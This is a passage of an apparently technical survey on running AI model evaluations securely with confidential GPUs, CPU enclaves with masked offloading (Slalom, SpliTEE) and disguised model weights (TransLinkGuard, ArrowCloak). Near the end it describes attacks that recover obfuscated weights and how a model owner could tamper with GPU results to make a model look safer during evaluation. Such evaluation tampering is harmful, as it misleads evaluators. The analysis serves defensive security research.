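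Real serving software usually cannot record a whole step. vLLM breaks the graph at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, so it still sends about 185 commands per step. In Asad and Grunseid's test with eight prompts at once, its throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. They expect the loss to shrink to around 15% with the larger batches common in commercial use, because each step takes longer while the added delay stays the same.

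A second delay arises after each token, when the GPU has to send the token to the CPU to be passed on. On an ordinary GPU, this small copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait until the copy finishes, which leaves the GPU idle. When a small model processed 64 prompts at once, Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilization fall from 74% to 57% and throughput fall by 39%. The GPU also drew less power, which confirms that it was waiting rather than encrypting data.

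Yin and Wang trace most of the slowdown they measured to small copies in the other direction. At each step, vLLM sent the GPU six short lists of positions, each from freshly allocated memory. Such a copy took 32 microseconds on average without protection and 1,389 with it. Over the profiled run, these copies account for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Yin and Wang rule out the overhead of sending commands, while Asad and Grunseid blame it for nearly all the slowdown in their vLLM test. The two teams used different models and very different batch sizes (128 prompts against 8), so both may be right about their own runs, but a formula fitted to one would predict the other poorly.

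Encryption also slows large transfers, though this matters less for an evaluation. It cut the rate at which one program could send data to a B300 from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Once the weights are on the GPU, little other data needs to be transferred, so the main effect is a slow start. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential GPU with vLLM's standard loader, but only 8.4 seconds with a loader that opened several encrypted channels in parallel. An evaluator who loads the model once and then runs it for hours could accept either loading time.

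### Why the Blackwell studies differ

Most of the disagreement is about software. Both teams found heavy losses with serving software as shipped, but the losses nearly disappeared once the software no longer relied on copies happening in the background. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait for each token to a separate worker thread so the main program could keep preparing the next step. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 ran within 1% of its normal speed at every load they tried, up to 32 prompts at once.

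Yin and Wang simply switched off the vLLM setting that tries to overlap the two tasks. Their results for one 27-billion-parameter model show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| vLLM setting | Unprotected, tokens per second | Protected, tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

An evaluator using this software should expect the protected model to lose about 9% of its speed compared with the best unprotected setting. The 1.2% figure is a fair measure of the slowdown with overlap off, but overlap makes the model faster, so nobody with an ordinary GPU would turn it off.

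Yin and Wang also tried a worker thread, which closed about half the gap between protected and unprotected speed when the server was very busy. With 512 prompts at once, it raised the protected model's speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 for the unprotected model. They state that it closes up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the resulting speed as a share of the unprotected speed. These were single runs on borrowed hardware that the team has since returned.

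Load explains some of the remaining variation. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, protection slowed the model by only 1.1%, but the server was receiving 1.19 requests a second and had spare capacity. An evaluation normally runs the machine at full speed, so the relevant losses are those at full load.

The slowdown also depends on the type of test. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 14% with 256-token replies and 1% with 2,048-token replies, though repeated runs put the second figure nearer 3%. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a great deal of data, and a long reply spreads that delay over more tokens. An enclave would therefore slow a multiple-choice test that asks for a single letter more than most tests, unless the model reasons at length first.

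Tests that run only a few conversations at a time, as some agent evaluations do, also slow down considerably with unpatched software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on eight B300s with standard vLLM. Protection increased the delay between tokens by 118% for a single request and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. They also warn against speculative decoding, which means guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. It speeds up an ordinary GPU, but on a confidential one the extra exchanges with the CPU roughly tripled the overhead, to about 70%.

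The slowdown is greater for evaluators who examine a model's internals. Verma and Drean mention interpretability tools that cannot use CUDA graphs and have to send every command separately. In their tests, running vLLM without CUDA graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

### Several GPUs in one enclave

A model too large for one GPU is usually split so that each GPU holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs must then add up their partial results after each layer, many times for every token. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting this traffic on Blackwell GPUs reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18% and increased the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

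Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and almost the same delay on H200s, an earlier model whose links carry unencrypted data, so encryption may not be the main cause. They suspect that the GPU's firmware does extra bookkeeping before each exchange, but they could not check because NVIDIA's code is closed. Blackwell GPUs also lose a shortcut because the switch that connects them, which can normally do the adding itself, is outside the protected area and cannot read the encrypted data.

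The simplest remedy is to split the model across fewer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid moved a 229-billion-parameter model from eight GPUs to four, which cut the overhead from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. They also recommend dividing the work so that the GPUs exchange data less often, such as by giving each GPU a different group of prompts.

Training involves much heavier traffic between GPUs, which matters if an evaluator wants to fine-tune the model during a test. An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found that training on four confidential GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending the data in larger batches reduced the GPT-2 figure to about 3 times. On eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10% to 13% with standard 16-bit arithmetic.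 Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 21% to 30% with different software and models.

Attestation is also incomplete when GPUs share an enclave. On a B300 server, the host runs the program that decides which GPUs can exchange data. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can check the GPUs but cannot verify this program or the routes it has set. If the model's owner is also the host, the evaluator has to trust the owner to have set up the program and routes correctly.

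### Models spread over many machines

None of the 2026 studies measured a model that spans several machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight Blackwell GPUs, all in one server. Eight B300s have about 2,300 GB of memory, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each, so a model too large for a dozen H100s can now fit in a single enclave. An evaluator with many prompts can also run complete copies of the model on separate machines, which don't need to exchange data. The one-server limit applies when one copy is too large for a server, or when the owner's software relies on several servers working together. Some companies use one group of machines to process the prompts and another to generate the replies.

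Confidential mode is likely to slow down a model that runs across several machines considerably, because it stops network cards from reading a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other machine's CPU and on to the second GPU, with encryption on the way. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes a second for this route on H100s, compared with 40 without protection. They add that encrypting the network connection itself can reduce performance by up to 90%. The effect on a model's speed depends on how often the machines have to communicate, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

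Newer hardware could change the limit. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports large gains over Blackwell in the system's first public speed tests, in November 2026, but gives no results in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes performance as "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements. Faster chips could also increase the relative overhead. Yin and Wang found that the same vLLM workload lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300, because the arithmetic was faster on the B300 but reaching the GPU was not.

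A published standard called TDISP is designed to reduce that slowdown by letting the GPU read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly instead of through a shared staging area. It requires hardware and driver support, which the system Asad and Grunseid used did not yet have.

### What remains of the performance case

Researchers first proposed splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU when enclaves had no GPU of their own. Chrapek and colleagues note that most earlier work put only part of the model in the enclave because enclaves were slow. This was a strong argument at the time, because the alternative was to run everything on a CPU. Using a GPU could make a model many times faster, so splitting the model could still save a lot of time even though disguising the data added some.

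An alternative protocol has little room to be faster than a confidential GPU. If protection slows a model by 5%, an alternative with no overhead would save only about 5%, and any design whose masks or extra messages add more than that is slower than the enclave. Stock software can still lose a third of its speed or more, but installing a patch is much easier than adopting a new protocol and does not weaken the security.

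The original argument still holds where no confidential GPU is available or the enclave can't use one. Older and cheaper GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode, and an evaluator may have access to nothing else. Some parties may also prefer a small process enclave because it has less code to trust, but these enclaves still have no GPU. For a model that spans many servers, the comparison remains open because neither side has been measured. For the usual case of a model that fits on one modern server, the main reason to use an alternative is now to avoid having to trust the hardware, and split execution still requires that trust.

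## Can an enclave pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU without revealing the test?

A CPU enclave can safely use an ordinary GPU if the GPU receives only disguised numbers. The disguise must hide the test from whoever controls the GPU, and the enclave must be able to remove it afterwards with little computation. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) achieved both for the image classifiers of the time, and later designs build on its method. The method suits language models less well because some of their steps are hard to disguise.

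### Masking an input

Most of a neural network's computation is in linear steps, which multiply the data by fixed tables of weights. Non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, come between them. In VGG16, one of the classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested, the non-linear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom runs the non-linear steps in the enclave and sends the linear ones to the GPU.

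The enclave hides each input by adding a random number, called a mask. It uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, only the numbers from 0 to 100 exist, and 101 counts as 0. Suppose that the secret input is 7 and the weight is 5:

1. Before the test, the enclave picks a random mask, 90, and works out its effect. 90 × 5 is 450, which is 46 modulo 101.
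2. During the test, the enclave adds the mask to the input and sends the GPU 97.
3. The GPU multiplies 97 by 5, gets 485, which is 81 modulo 101, and returns 81.
4. The enclave subtracts 46 and gets 35, which is 7 × 5.

The 97 doesn't reveal the input, because any input could have produced it. An input of 20 with a mask of 77 would also have given 97, and the enclave was just as likely to pick 77 as 90. This is a one-time pad, which *TEESlice* (2024) describes as unbreakable if the mask is as large as the data and the enclave never reuses it. Slalom generates its masks from a secret seed using a cipher, so its secrecy also depends on the cipher.

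For a list of inputs x, a list of masks r and a table of weights W, the same steps give W(x + r) − Wr = Wx. The enclave does one addition per input and one subtraction per output, and the GPU does all the multiplying. *MirageNet* (2026) uses the same step, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds it in several other systems, though their main aim is to protect the weights.

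### Checking the GPU's answer

Masking keeps the input secret, but the GPU could still return a wrong answer. The enclave can check the answer with a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds found in 1977, which takes less computation than redoing the multiplication. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, the enclave draws a random list of numbers s and compares Cs with A(Bs). If C is correct, the two always match.

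For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their product C has the rows (4, 7) and (10, 15). If the enclave draws s = (2, 3), then Bs is (7, 11) and A(Bs) is (29, 65). Cs is also (29, 65), so the enclave accepts. If the GPU had returned 16 instead of 15, Cs would have been (29, 68) and the enclave would have rejected the answer.

A GPU with access to s could cheat by changing the second row to (13, 13), which also gives 65 when s is (2, 3). But s is secret, and for each possible first number in s, only one second number modulo 101 would let this forgery pass, so its chance of passing is 1 in 101. In general, a wrong answer has at most a 1/|S| chance of passing, where |S| is the number of values that each entry of s can take. Repeating the check k times reduces this to 1/|S|ᵏ. Slalom checks each layer twice, with about a million possible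 values for each entry. Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the GPU would have less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing off a wrong result from a 50-layer network.

The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a list three times (Bs, then A(Bs), then Cs), at n² multiplications each, for a total of 3n². In the small example, the check takes more work than the original calculation, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. But when n is 4,096, it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion. Tramèr and Boneh found a much smaller speedup inside a real enclave, where checking was four to eight times faster than computing on matrices up to 2,048 wide.

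The check takes even less computation because the weights don't change during a test. The enclave can compute Ws in advance and then compare y·s with x·(Ws), where x is a layer's input and y is its output. This takes only one multiplication for each number in x and y. Computing Ws in advance also means the enclave no longer needs the full weights in memory. This reduced the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB, which mattered in 2018 because Intel's enclaves had only 128 MB.

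Slalom reuses the same secret s for many checks, which slightly raises the chance of missing an error. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) includes a similar but stricter optional check. The protected verifier freezes the GPU's answer before drawing fresh random numbers, so the GPU cannot tailor its answer to them.

With both masking and checks, Slalom ran VGG16 10.7 times as fast as an enclave alone, but ran a version of MobileNet, a network designed to need little arithmetic, only 4.1 times as fast. The enclave was a slow baseline because it used a single thread of a desktop processor. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom reached at most about a fifth of the GPU's speed.

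### Why language models are harder to split

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which at each layer multiplies each token's data by fixed weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Masking works for this multiplication, but the next step, attention, multiplies the queries by the keys to score how much each token should draw on earlier ones. The queries and keys are both secret because they come from the prompt.

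Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, show what goes wrong if the enclave masks both. With queries Q, keys K and masks M and N, the GPU computes

(Q + M)(K + N) = QK + QN + MK + MN.

The enclave needs only QK, so it has to subtract the other three terms. It can prepare MN in advance, but QN and MK depend on the prompt, and computing either of them takes as much work as computing QK.

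Xue and colleagues have the GPU compute these terms too. The enclave adds scaled copies of the masks as extra rows and columns, then shuffles the rows and columns so that the GPU cannot tell masks from masked data. This doubles the size of both matrices and so quadruples the GPU's multiplications. The security is also doubtful. Xue and colleagues count how many shuffles an attacker would have to try, but an attacker might be able to solve for the masks instead of guessing. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, call the method ad hoc and susceptible to algebraic attacks, and note that it has no security proof.

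Subtraction no longer removes the mask when a step is non-linear. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero should turn −3 into 0. With a mask of 5, the GPU would receive 2 and return 2. The enclave would then subtract 5, the function's output for the mask alone, and get −3. The enclave therefore has to perform each non-linear step itself and then send the data back to the GPU.

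In an image classifier, these steps are quick. A transformer also has SoftMax, which uses exponentials to turn the attention scores into proportions. Each layer runs several copies of the attention step in parallel, called heads. The number of scores in each head grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 6,000-token prompt produces 36 million scores per head. Xue and colleagues found that attention multiplication took about 55% of the enclave's time and SoftMax about 35%.

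In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of splitting the work between an Intel TDX enclave and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and did not mask the data, so a private version would have been slower. A plain split handled 6,000-token prompts somewhat faster than the enclave alone. But when the models wrote 10,000-token replies, the reported speeds imply that the split was about 1.7 times slower than the enclave alone, mainly because the enclave had to keep sending the keys and values of earlier tokens to the GPU. They had limited the GPU to storing 2,000 tokens, which made this worse, but a private design could not leave readable keys and values on the GPU anyway.

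Chen and colleagues' own design, VeriAttn, was two to five times faster than either alternative in these tests. The GPU carries out nearly all of the attention step, and the enclave only checks the results. This protects correctness but not secrecy, and they describe adding secrecy as a challenge for future research.

### Whole numbers and work done in advance

A one-time pad also requires whole numbers, because every possible mask has to be equally likely. A mask can be drawn that way from the whole numbers from 0 to 100, for example, but not from all decimal numbers. Language models use decimals, so the enclave has to round the inputs and weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale. Slalom multiplies each value by 256 and rounds it, then works modulo 16,777,213, a number large enough that the true results do not wrap around. The rounding lowered the accuracy of its image classifiers by less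 than half a percentage point. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report an accuracy loss of up to 1.9% for the transformers that Xue and colleagues tested.

Freivalds' check is easier to adapt to decimals. Chen and colleagues draw s from a bell curve and accept small differences, because honest GPUs also make rounding errors. In 1,000 trials for each type of check, the checks caught every error the researchers introduced and rejected no honest results. But those errors were random changes of at least 0.01, and an attacker controlling the GPU could choose smaller ones that stay within the tolerance.

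To prepare each mask r, the enclave has to compute Wr, the same multiplication that splitting the model was meant to move to the GPU. The enclave can't pass this computation to the GPU, because that would reveal the mask. Splitting the model therefore moves much of the enclave's work earlier rather than removing it. The enclave can prepare many masks in one batch, which is more efficient than generating text one token at a time, but the work still grows with the length of the test.

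Tramèr and Boneh consider it worthwhile to prepare masks in advance when requests arrive at irregular intervals and need quick answers, since the enclave can do this while it is idle. An evaluation is usually one long job, and the evaluator cares more about when it finishes than about the delay before each reply. Preparing masks the night before would help with a short test, but for a long one the preparation should count toward the total time.

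Storage is another limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, a rough count from the model's dimensions puts the masks and their effects at about 4 MB for every token read or written, so a million-token evaluation would need about 4 TB. The enclave can encrypt this material and keep it on an ordinary disk, but must then read it back fast enough to keep up with the GPU.

### SpliTEE: noise instead of a one-time pad

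SpliTEE, from September 2026, adds random Gaussian noise to the original decimals without converting them to whole numbers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built it with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU in the same computer. As in Slalom, the enclave generates the noise and computes its effect on the result in advance, uses each piece of noise only once, and subtracts its effect from the GPU's answer.

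The GPU multiplies by the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, by most of the other weights in each layer, and by the final table that scores every possible next token. Attention, SoftMax and the other non-linear steps stay in the enclave, so SpliTEE never has to multiply two masked quantities. The down projection, a linear step, also stays there because its inputs can vary so widely that hiding them would take a lot of noise, and removing the noise afterwards left rounding errors that drastically changed the model's output.

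Batan Arachchige and colleagues timed Llama-3.2-3B on 45 prompts of about 100 tokens each, with replies of 100 to 800 tokens. The table shows the average times relative to an unprotected GPU.

| Where the model runs | Time relative to an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|
| Unprotected GPU | 1 |
| Enclave and GPU, with noise (SpliTEE) | 8.4 |
| CPU without an enclave | 13 |
| Enclave on the CPU | 14 |

SpliTEE was thus about 1.7 times as fast as the enclave alone. The gain was larger with Qwen3-4B, where SpliTEE took up to 36 seconds for 800 tokens and the enclave took almost 83. Adding the noise increased the running time of the split computation by only 8% to 9%. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from the work that stays in the enclave and from moving data back and forth. The down projection alone holds about a fifth of Llama's weights. If the enclave needs 14 times as long as the GPU to process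 them, this step would make SpliTEE take about three times as long as the GPU even if everything else took no time.

The team also adapted Slalom's one-time pad to the same models, without Freivalds' check. SpliTEE was at most 43% faster than this version, but it changed the model's replies much less when both were compared with the unprotected model on 100 prompts. Smaller values of the parameter ε mean more noise. The similarity column shows how close the replies were in meaning, as measured by another model.

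| Masking | Identical replies | Matching tokens | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpliTEE, ε about 0.08 | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 0.5 | 67% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted Slalom | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues say that Slalom's loss of accuracy can't be tuned, which seems too strong. They tried only 8-bit numbers and one modulus, and finer rounding with a larger modulus should bring the replies closer to the original, though it would be somewhat slower. They also didn't measure benchmark scores. A single changed token can alter the wording of everything after it without making the answer wrong, so the proportion of identical replies probably exaggerates the effect on a score.

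### How much the noise hides

The noise in SpliTEE provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from noisy data. This protection is weaker than that of a one-time pad, which makes the GPU equally likely to see any number, whatever the input. Noisy numbers cluster around the true value, so each one reveals a little about it. If the enclave sent the same value 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the copies would cut the error to a tenth, whereas averaging 100 copies protected by fresh one-time pads would reveal nothing.

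Batan Arachchige and colleagues set the noise by working out the largest change that replacing one token could make to the data sent to the GPU. They call this the sensitivity, Δ, and use noise with a standard deviation of Δ/ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who knows that a token is one of two candidates and sees a single noisy copy of its data could guess correctly at most 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

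But the GPU sees much more than one copy. The privacy losses add up, so k noisy copies have an effective ε of √k times the original. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and each sends at least three different inputs to the GPU. That makes at least 84 copies per token, enough to raise an ε of 1 to about 9. At that level, an attacker could guess correctly more than 99.99% of the time without violating the guarantee. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their stated guarantee leaves out this accumulation, and say that including it would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

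The real leak is probably much smaller, because Δ describes the worst case. To test this, the team trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data sent to the GPU. Without noise, the model recovered about 70% of the tokens, and its reconstructions were 80% similar in meaning to the originals. With noise at ε = 1, the similarity fell to about 5%, and the reconstructions shared fewer tokens with the originals than two unrelated prompts usually share.

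The attack also failed at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is worthless, but succeeded at 2,500. Either the noise at ε = 1 is far stronger than necessary or the attack is weak, and the experiment doesn't show which. The attack used data from only the first layer, while the GPU's operator would see data from all 28. Batan Arachchige and colleagues argue that fresh noise makes a stronger attacker unlikely to do much better, but they did not test an attack that combined data from multiple layers.

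If the model's owner suspects that the test includes a particular public question, it may be able to confirm this by running the question through its own model and checking how well the results fit the noisy data from every layer. Confirming a guess is easier than recovering an unknown prompt, and SpliTEE's experiments did not cover this kind of attack. A private test made of entirely new questions would be less exposed.

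### Who should run the GPU in an evaluation?

Neither Tramèr and Boneh nor Batan Arachchige and colleagues discuss evaluations, so applying their designs to one is an inference. Both assume a customer with a private input and a company that owns the model and the computer. In an evaluation, the evaluator would take the customer's place. If the model's owner runs the GPU, only the test has to be masked, because the owner already has the weights. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, if the enclave is secure, the customer learns no more about the company's model than the output reveals.

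The evaluator would check the enclave's attestation and send the enclave the encrypted test. The enclave would mask the data from each question, use the owner's GPU for the multiplications and grade the replies itself. The replies would stay secret too, because the model processes each token it writes in the same way as the prompt. But the owner could still learn the approximate length of each question and reply from the number of tokens the GPU processed, unless the enclave padded them.

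An evaluation also needs a way to check the GPU's answers, and SpliTEE does not have one. Batan Arachchige and colleagues assume that the company is semi-honest because companies want to protect their reputations, but an owner under evaluation could be malicious. Swapping in another model's weights would mostly backfire, because the noise effects that the enclave had computed in advance would no longer match the noise in the results. But the owner could add a fixed list of numbers to the GPU's results, and the enclave would not remove them when it subtracted the noise effects. Researchers already use such additions to steer models, for example to make them refuse more requests, so an owner could make its model look safer without reading any of the questions.

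Freivalds' check would catch this in Slalom. It would also help establish which model was tested, because the enclave could hash the weights it uses for the checks. For SpliTEE, the decimal version of the check that Chen and colleagues use might work with a tolerance wide enough for the errors the noise leaves behind, but nobody has tested that combination.

Even with a check, split execution would be a slow choice where a confidential GPU is available. Batan Arachchige and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to perform well below ordinary ones, but the measurements described earlier show losses of only a few percent with well-configured software. An evaluation that takes 10 hours on an ordinary GPU would take about 11 hours at an 8% loss, or about 19 at the 48% loss seen with unpatched software. At the average slowdown in SpliTEE's tests, it would take 84 hours, apparently not counting the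 time to prepare the noise. These figures come from different models and machines, and nobody has compared the two approaches directly, but those differences would not easily explain such a large gap.

Splitting is still an option for older GPUs without a confidential mode, and Xue and colleagues extend the argument to other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. It also means the evaluator no longer has to trust the GPU's maker, although it must still trust the CPU's maker. But splitting is suitable only when the owner runs the GPU, because an evaluator or third party running it could read the weights directly from its memory, however well the enclave masked the test.

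## Can model weights be disguised well enough to run on an untrusted GPU?

If the evaluator supplies the GPU, the model has to be hidden instead of the test. An enclave on the evaluator's machine can keep the weights in protected memory, but the GPU needs some form of them to do the multiplications, and the evaluator can read whatever the GPU holds. Several research groups have therefore tried to disguise the weights in advance, so that the GPU can calculate with them but only the enclave can recover the correct results. Most of these groups were thinking of companies that want to install proprietary models on hardware they don't control, such as phones and customers' own servers. In an evaluation, the evaluator would take the place of the phone's user. If an outside company ran the GPU, the test would have to be hidden as well.

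### Locking a small matrix

These designs keep the secret needed to undo the disguise inside the enclave. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with the column of weights (3, 2) for the first output and (1, 4) for the second. With the inputs 1 and 2, the outputs should be 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

1. Before the test, the owner multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, which gives (6, 4) and (5, 20), and then swaps them.
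2. During the test, the GPU multiplies the inputs by the locked columns and returns 45 and 14.
3. The enclave swaps these back and divides them by 2 and 5, which gives 7 and 9.

The enclave needs only one division per output to use the key. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it would do 4,096 divisions per token while the GPU did nearly 17 million multiplications.

The weakness is that scaling a column doesn't change the ratio between its numbers. In (6, 4), the ratio is still 3 to 2. If the owner made the secret model by fine-tuning a public one, the public model might have the columns (3.1, 1.9) and (1, 4.2), and anyone could match each locked column to its public counterpart by comparing ratios.

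ArrowCloak (2025) changes the proportions too, by adding a multiple of one secret list of numbers to every column. If the list is (4, 6), the owner could add it once to (6, 4) and twice to (5, 20), which gives (10, 10) and (13, 32). The GPU receives these in swapped order and returns 77 and 30. The enclave multiplies the inputs by the secret list, which gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. It then subtracts 16 from the 30 and twice 16 from the 77 to recover 14 and 45. A real layer has thousands of columns, but the enclave still multiplies by only one list. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) put this correction at 0.2% of the arithmetic the enclave would need to run the protected layers of BERT-base, a small language model, by itself.

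### What the main designs hide

TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of a transformer so that most of the shuffles cancel out. Each layer outputs data in the secret order that the next layer's shuffled weights expect, so the GPU can compute most of each layer without the enclave's help. But before the last multiplication in each layer, the enclave has to put the data into a new secret order. The GPU's operator can see the data before this step, and could work out the new order by comparing the data before and after. The enclave therefore adds a mask before reordering, and subtracts the mask's effect from the GPU's result.

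ShadowNet, an earlier design for image classifiers, also masks the data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that ShadowNet gives the GPU some information about the mask to reduce the enclave's work, which helps anyone trying to steal the model. SOTER uses the simplest disguise, multiplying a whole layer by a single secret number.

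| Design | Disguise | Enclave's work during the test | What the GPU's operator still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | Shuffles and rescales the filters of an image classifier | Masks the inputs, removes the mask's effect and undoes the disguise | Some information about the mask |
| SOTER | Multiplies a layer by one secret number | Divides the result by that number | The layer's inputs and the proportions between all its weights |
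| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles each layer's weights | Masks and reorders the data, then removes the mask's effect | The weights, in the wrong order |
| ArrowCloak | Rescales the columns, adds multiples of one secret list and shuffles | Multiplies the inputs by the list, subtracts, rescales and reorders | Columns that all contain some of the same list |

TwinShield, the system of Xue and colleagues, would not stop an evaluator who ran the GPU from reading the weights. They advertise protection for both the model and the data, but under their threat model TwinShield hides the model only from the customer who sends the questions, and the company that runs the GPU may own the model. This makes TwinShield a successor to Slalom rather than a member of this family. Besides the attention step described earlier, it moves the exponentials in SoftMax to the GPU and adds a way to check them, which leaves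 the enclave a few additions and divisions. The GPU does about 87% of the computation. Xue and colleagues report 3.9 to 6.1 times the throughput of earlier approaches with checks on the GPU's answers, and 4.9 to 7.7 times without them.

### The cost of a fresh mask

As in Slalom, the enclave has to compute each mask's effect itself. In LLaMA-3 8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix that TransLinkGuard protects this way has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. The GPU does about 59 million multiplications with this matrix for each token, and the enclave would have to do as many for each fresh mask. Using the GPU would save the enclave work on the layer's other matrices but not on this one, which holds about a quarter of the layer's weights.

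Researchers at Rutgers University timed this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. With fresh masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. When processing eight prompts at once, it generated 0.5 tokens a second, while the unprotected model reached 240. At those speeds, an evaluation that generated a million tokens would take 23 days instead of a little over an hour. The enclave code ran on a single thread, so better code would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Preparing the masks before the test would only move that arithmetic earlier.

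Alternatively, the enclave can prepare a small set of masks at startup, store them with their effects, and blend them in random amounts whenever it needs a new one. The effect of a blend is the same blend of the stored effects, so the enclave doesn't have to multiply by the weights again. With ten stored masks, the memory needed per layer fell from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the calculation time fell from 70 milliseconds to 0.23. The first token arrived after 3.61 seconds, and the model generated 18.6 tokens a second.

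Even this version was about 13 times slower than the unprotected GPU. Batan Arachchige and colleagues measured a similar, 14-fold slowdown for a smaller model that ran entirely inside a CPU enclave. The hardware and models differ, but the comparison suggests that running locked weights on a GPU may be little faster than not using the GPU at all.

### Blended masks are not independent

The stored set saves time by replacing random masks with random blends of stored ones, but the Rutgers researchers show that these blends don't protect the weights as well. A true one-time pad for this matrix contains 14,336 independent numbers, while a blend of ten stored masks depends on only ten. Once an observer has seen slightly more than ten blends, those blends determine the pattern that all later ones must follow, and the masks no longer hide the order of the weights.

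The team recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about 6.2 minutes and those of one layer of the 405-billion-parameter version in about 101 minutes. If every layer takes equally long, a single thread would need a little over three hours for the smaller model's 32 layers and about nine days for the larger model's 126. The recovered 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and it ran at full speed because it no longer needed the enclave.

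Storing more masks only delayed the result in proportion to their number, and choosing a random subset for each blend did not prevent it either. For blends to be as good as fresh masks, the set would need as many masks as the matrix has rows. A set that large would take up more memory than the weights, and blending would take more arithmetic than computing a fresh mask's effect.

The team added the stored set to TransLinkGuard themselves, arguing that the design could not run a large language model at a usable speed without one. The result therefore counts against using a stored set, and against TransLinkGuard only if its users need one. SOTER's published design does use ten stored items, but to check the GPU's answers rather than to hide the weights. The same weakness lets whoever controls the GPU tell those checks apart from real work and tamper with the real work unnoticed.

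### Structure that survives ArrowCloak

According to Liu and colleagues, ArrowCloak's designers had shown that five earlier schemes left the proportions within each column intact, which was enough to match a disguised model to the public model it came from. To fix this, ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same list to every column, which prevents the comparison for any single column. But Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can identify this common part by examining the whole matrix at once. After removing it, the attacker can again use the column proportions to match the disguised model to the public one.

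They tested six small models, including BERT-base and GPT-2, and restored 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original order. The three text and image classifiers they reconstructed gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. For BERT-base, the whole process took under 12 seconds and required no queries to the protected model.

ArrowCloak's designers had also offered a mathematical argument that linked their scheme to learning with errors, the problem of solving a large set of equations after someone has added small random errors to them. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard, and many encryption schemes depend on it. To rely on that hardness, a designer has to show that anyone who could break the new scheme could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues object that ArrowCloak's designers argued in the opposite direction, by rewriting their scheme's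 equations in a form similar to learning with errors, which doesn't show that the equations are hard to solve.

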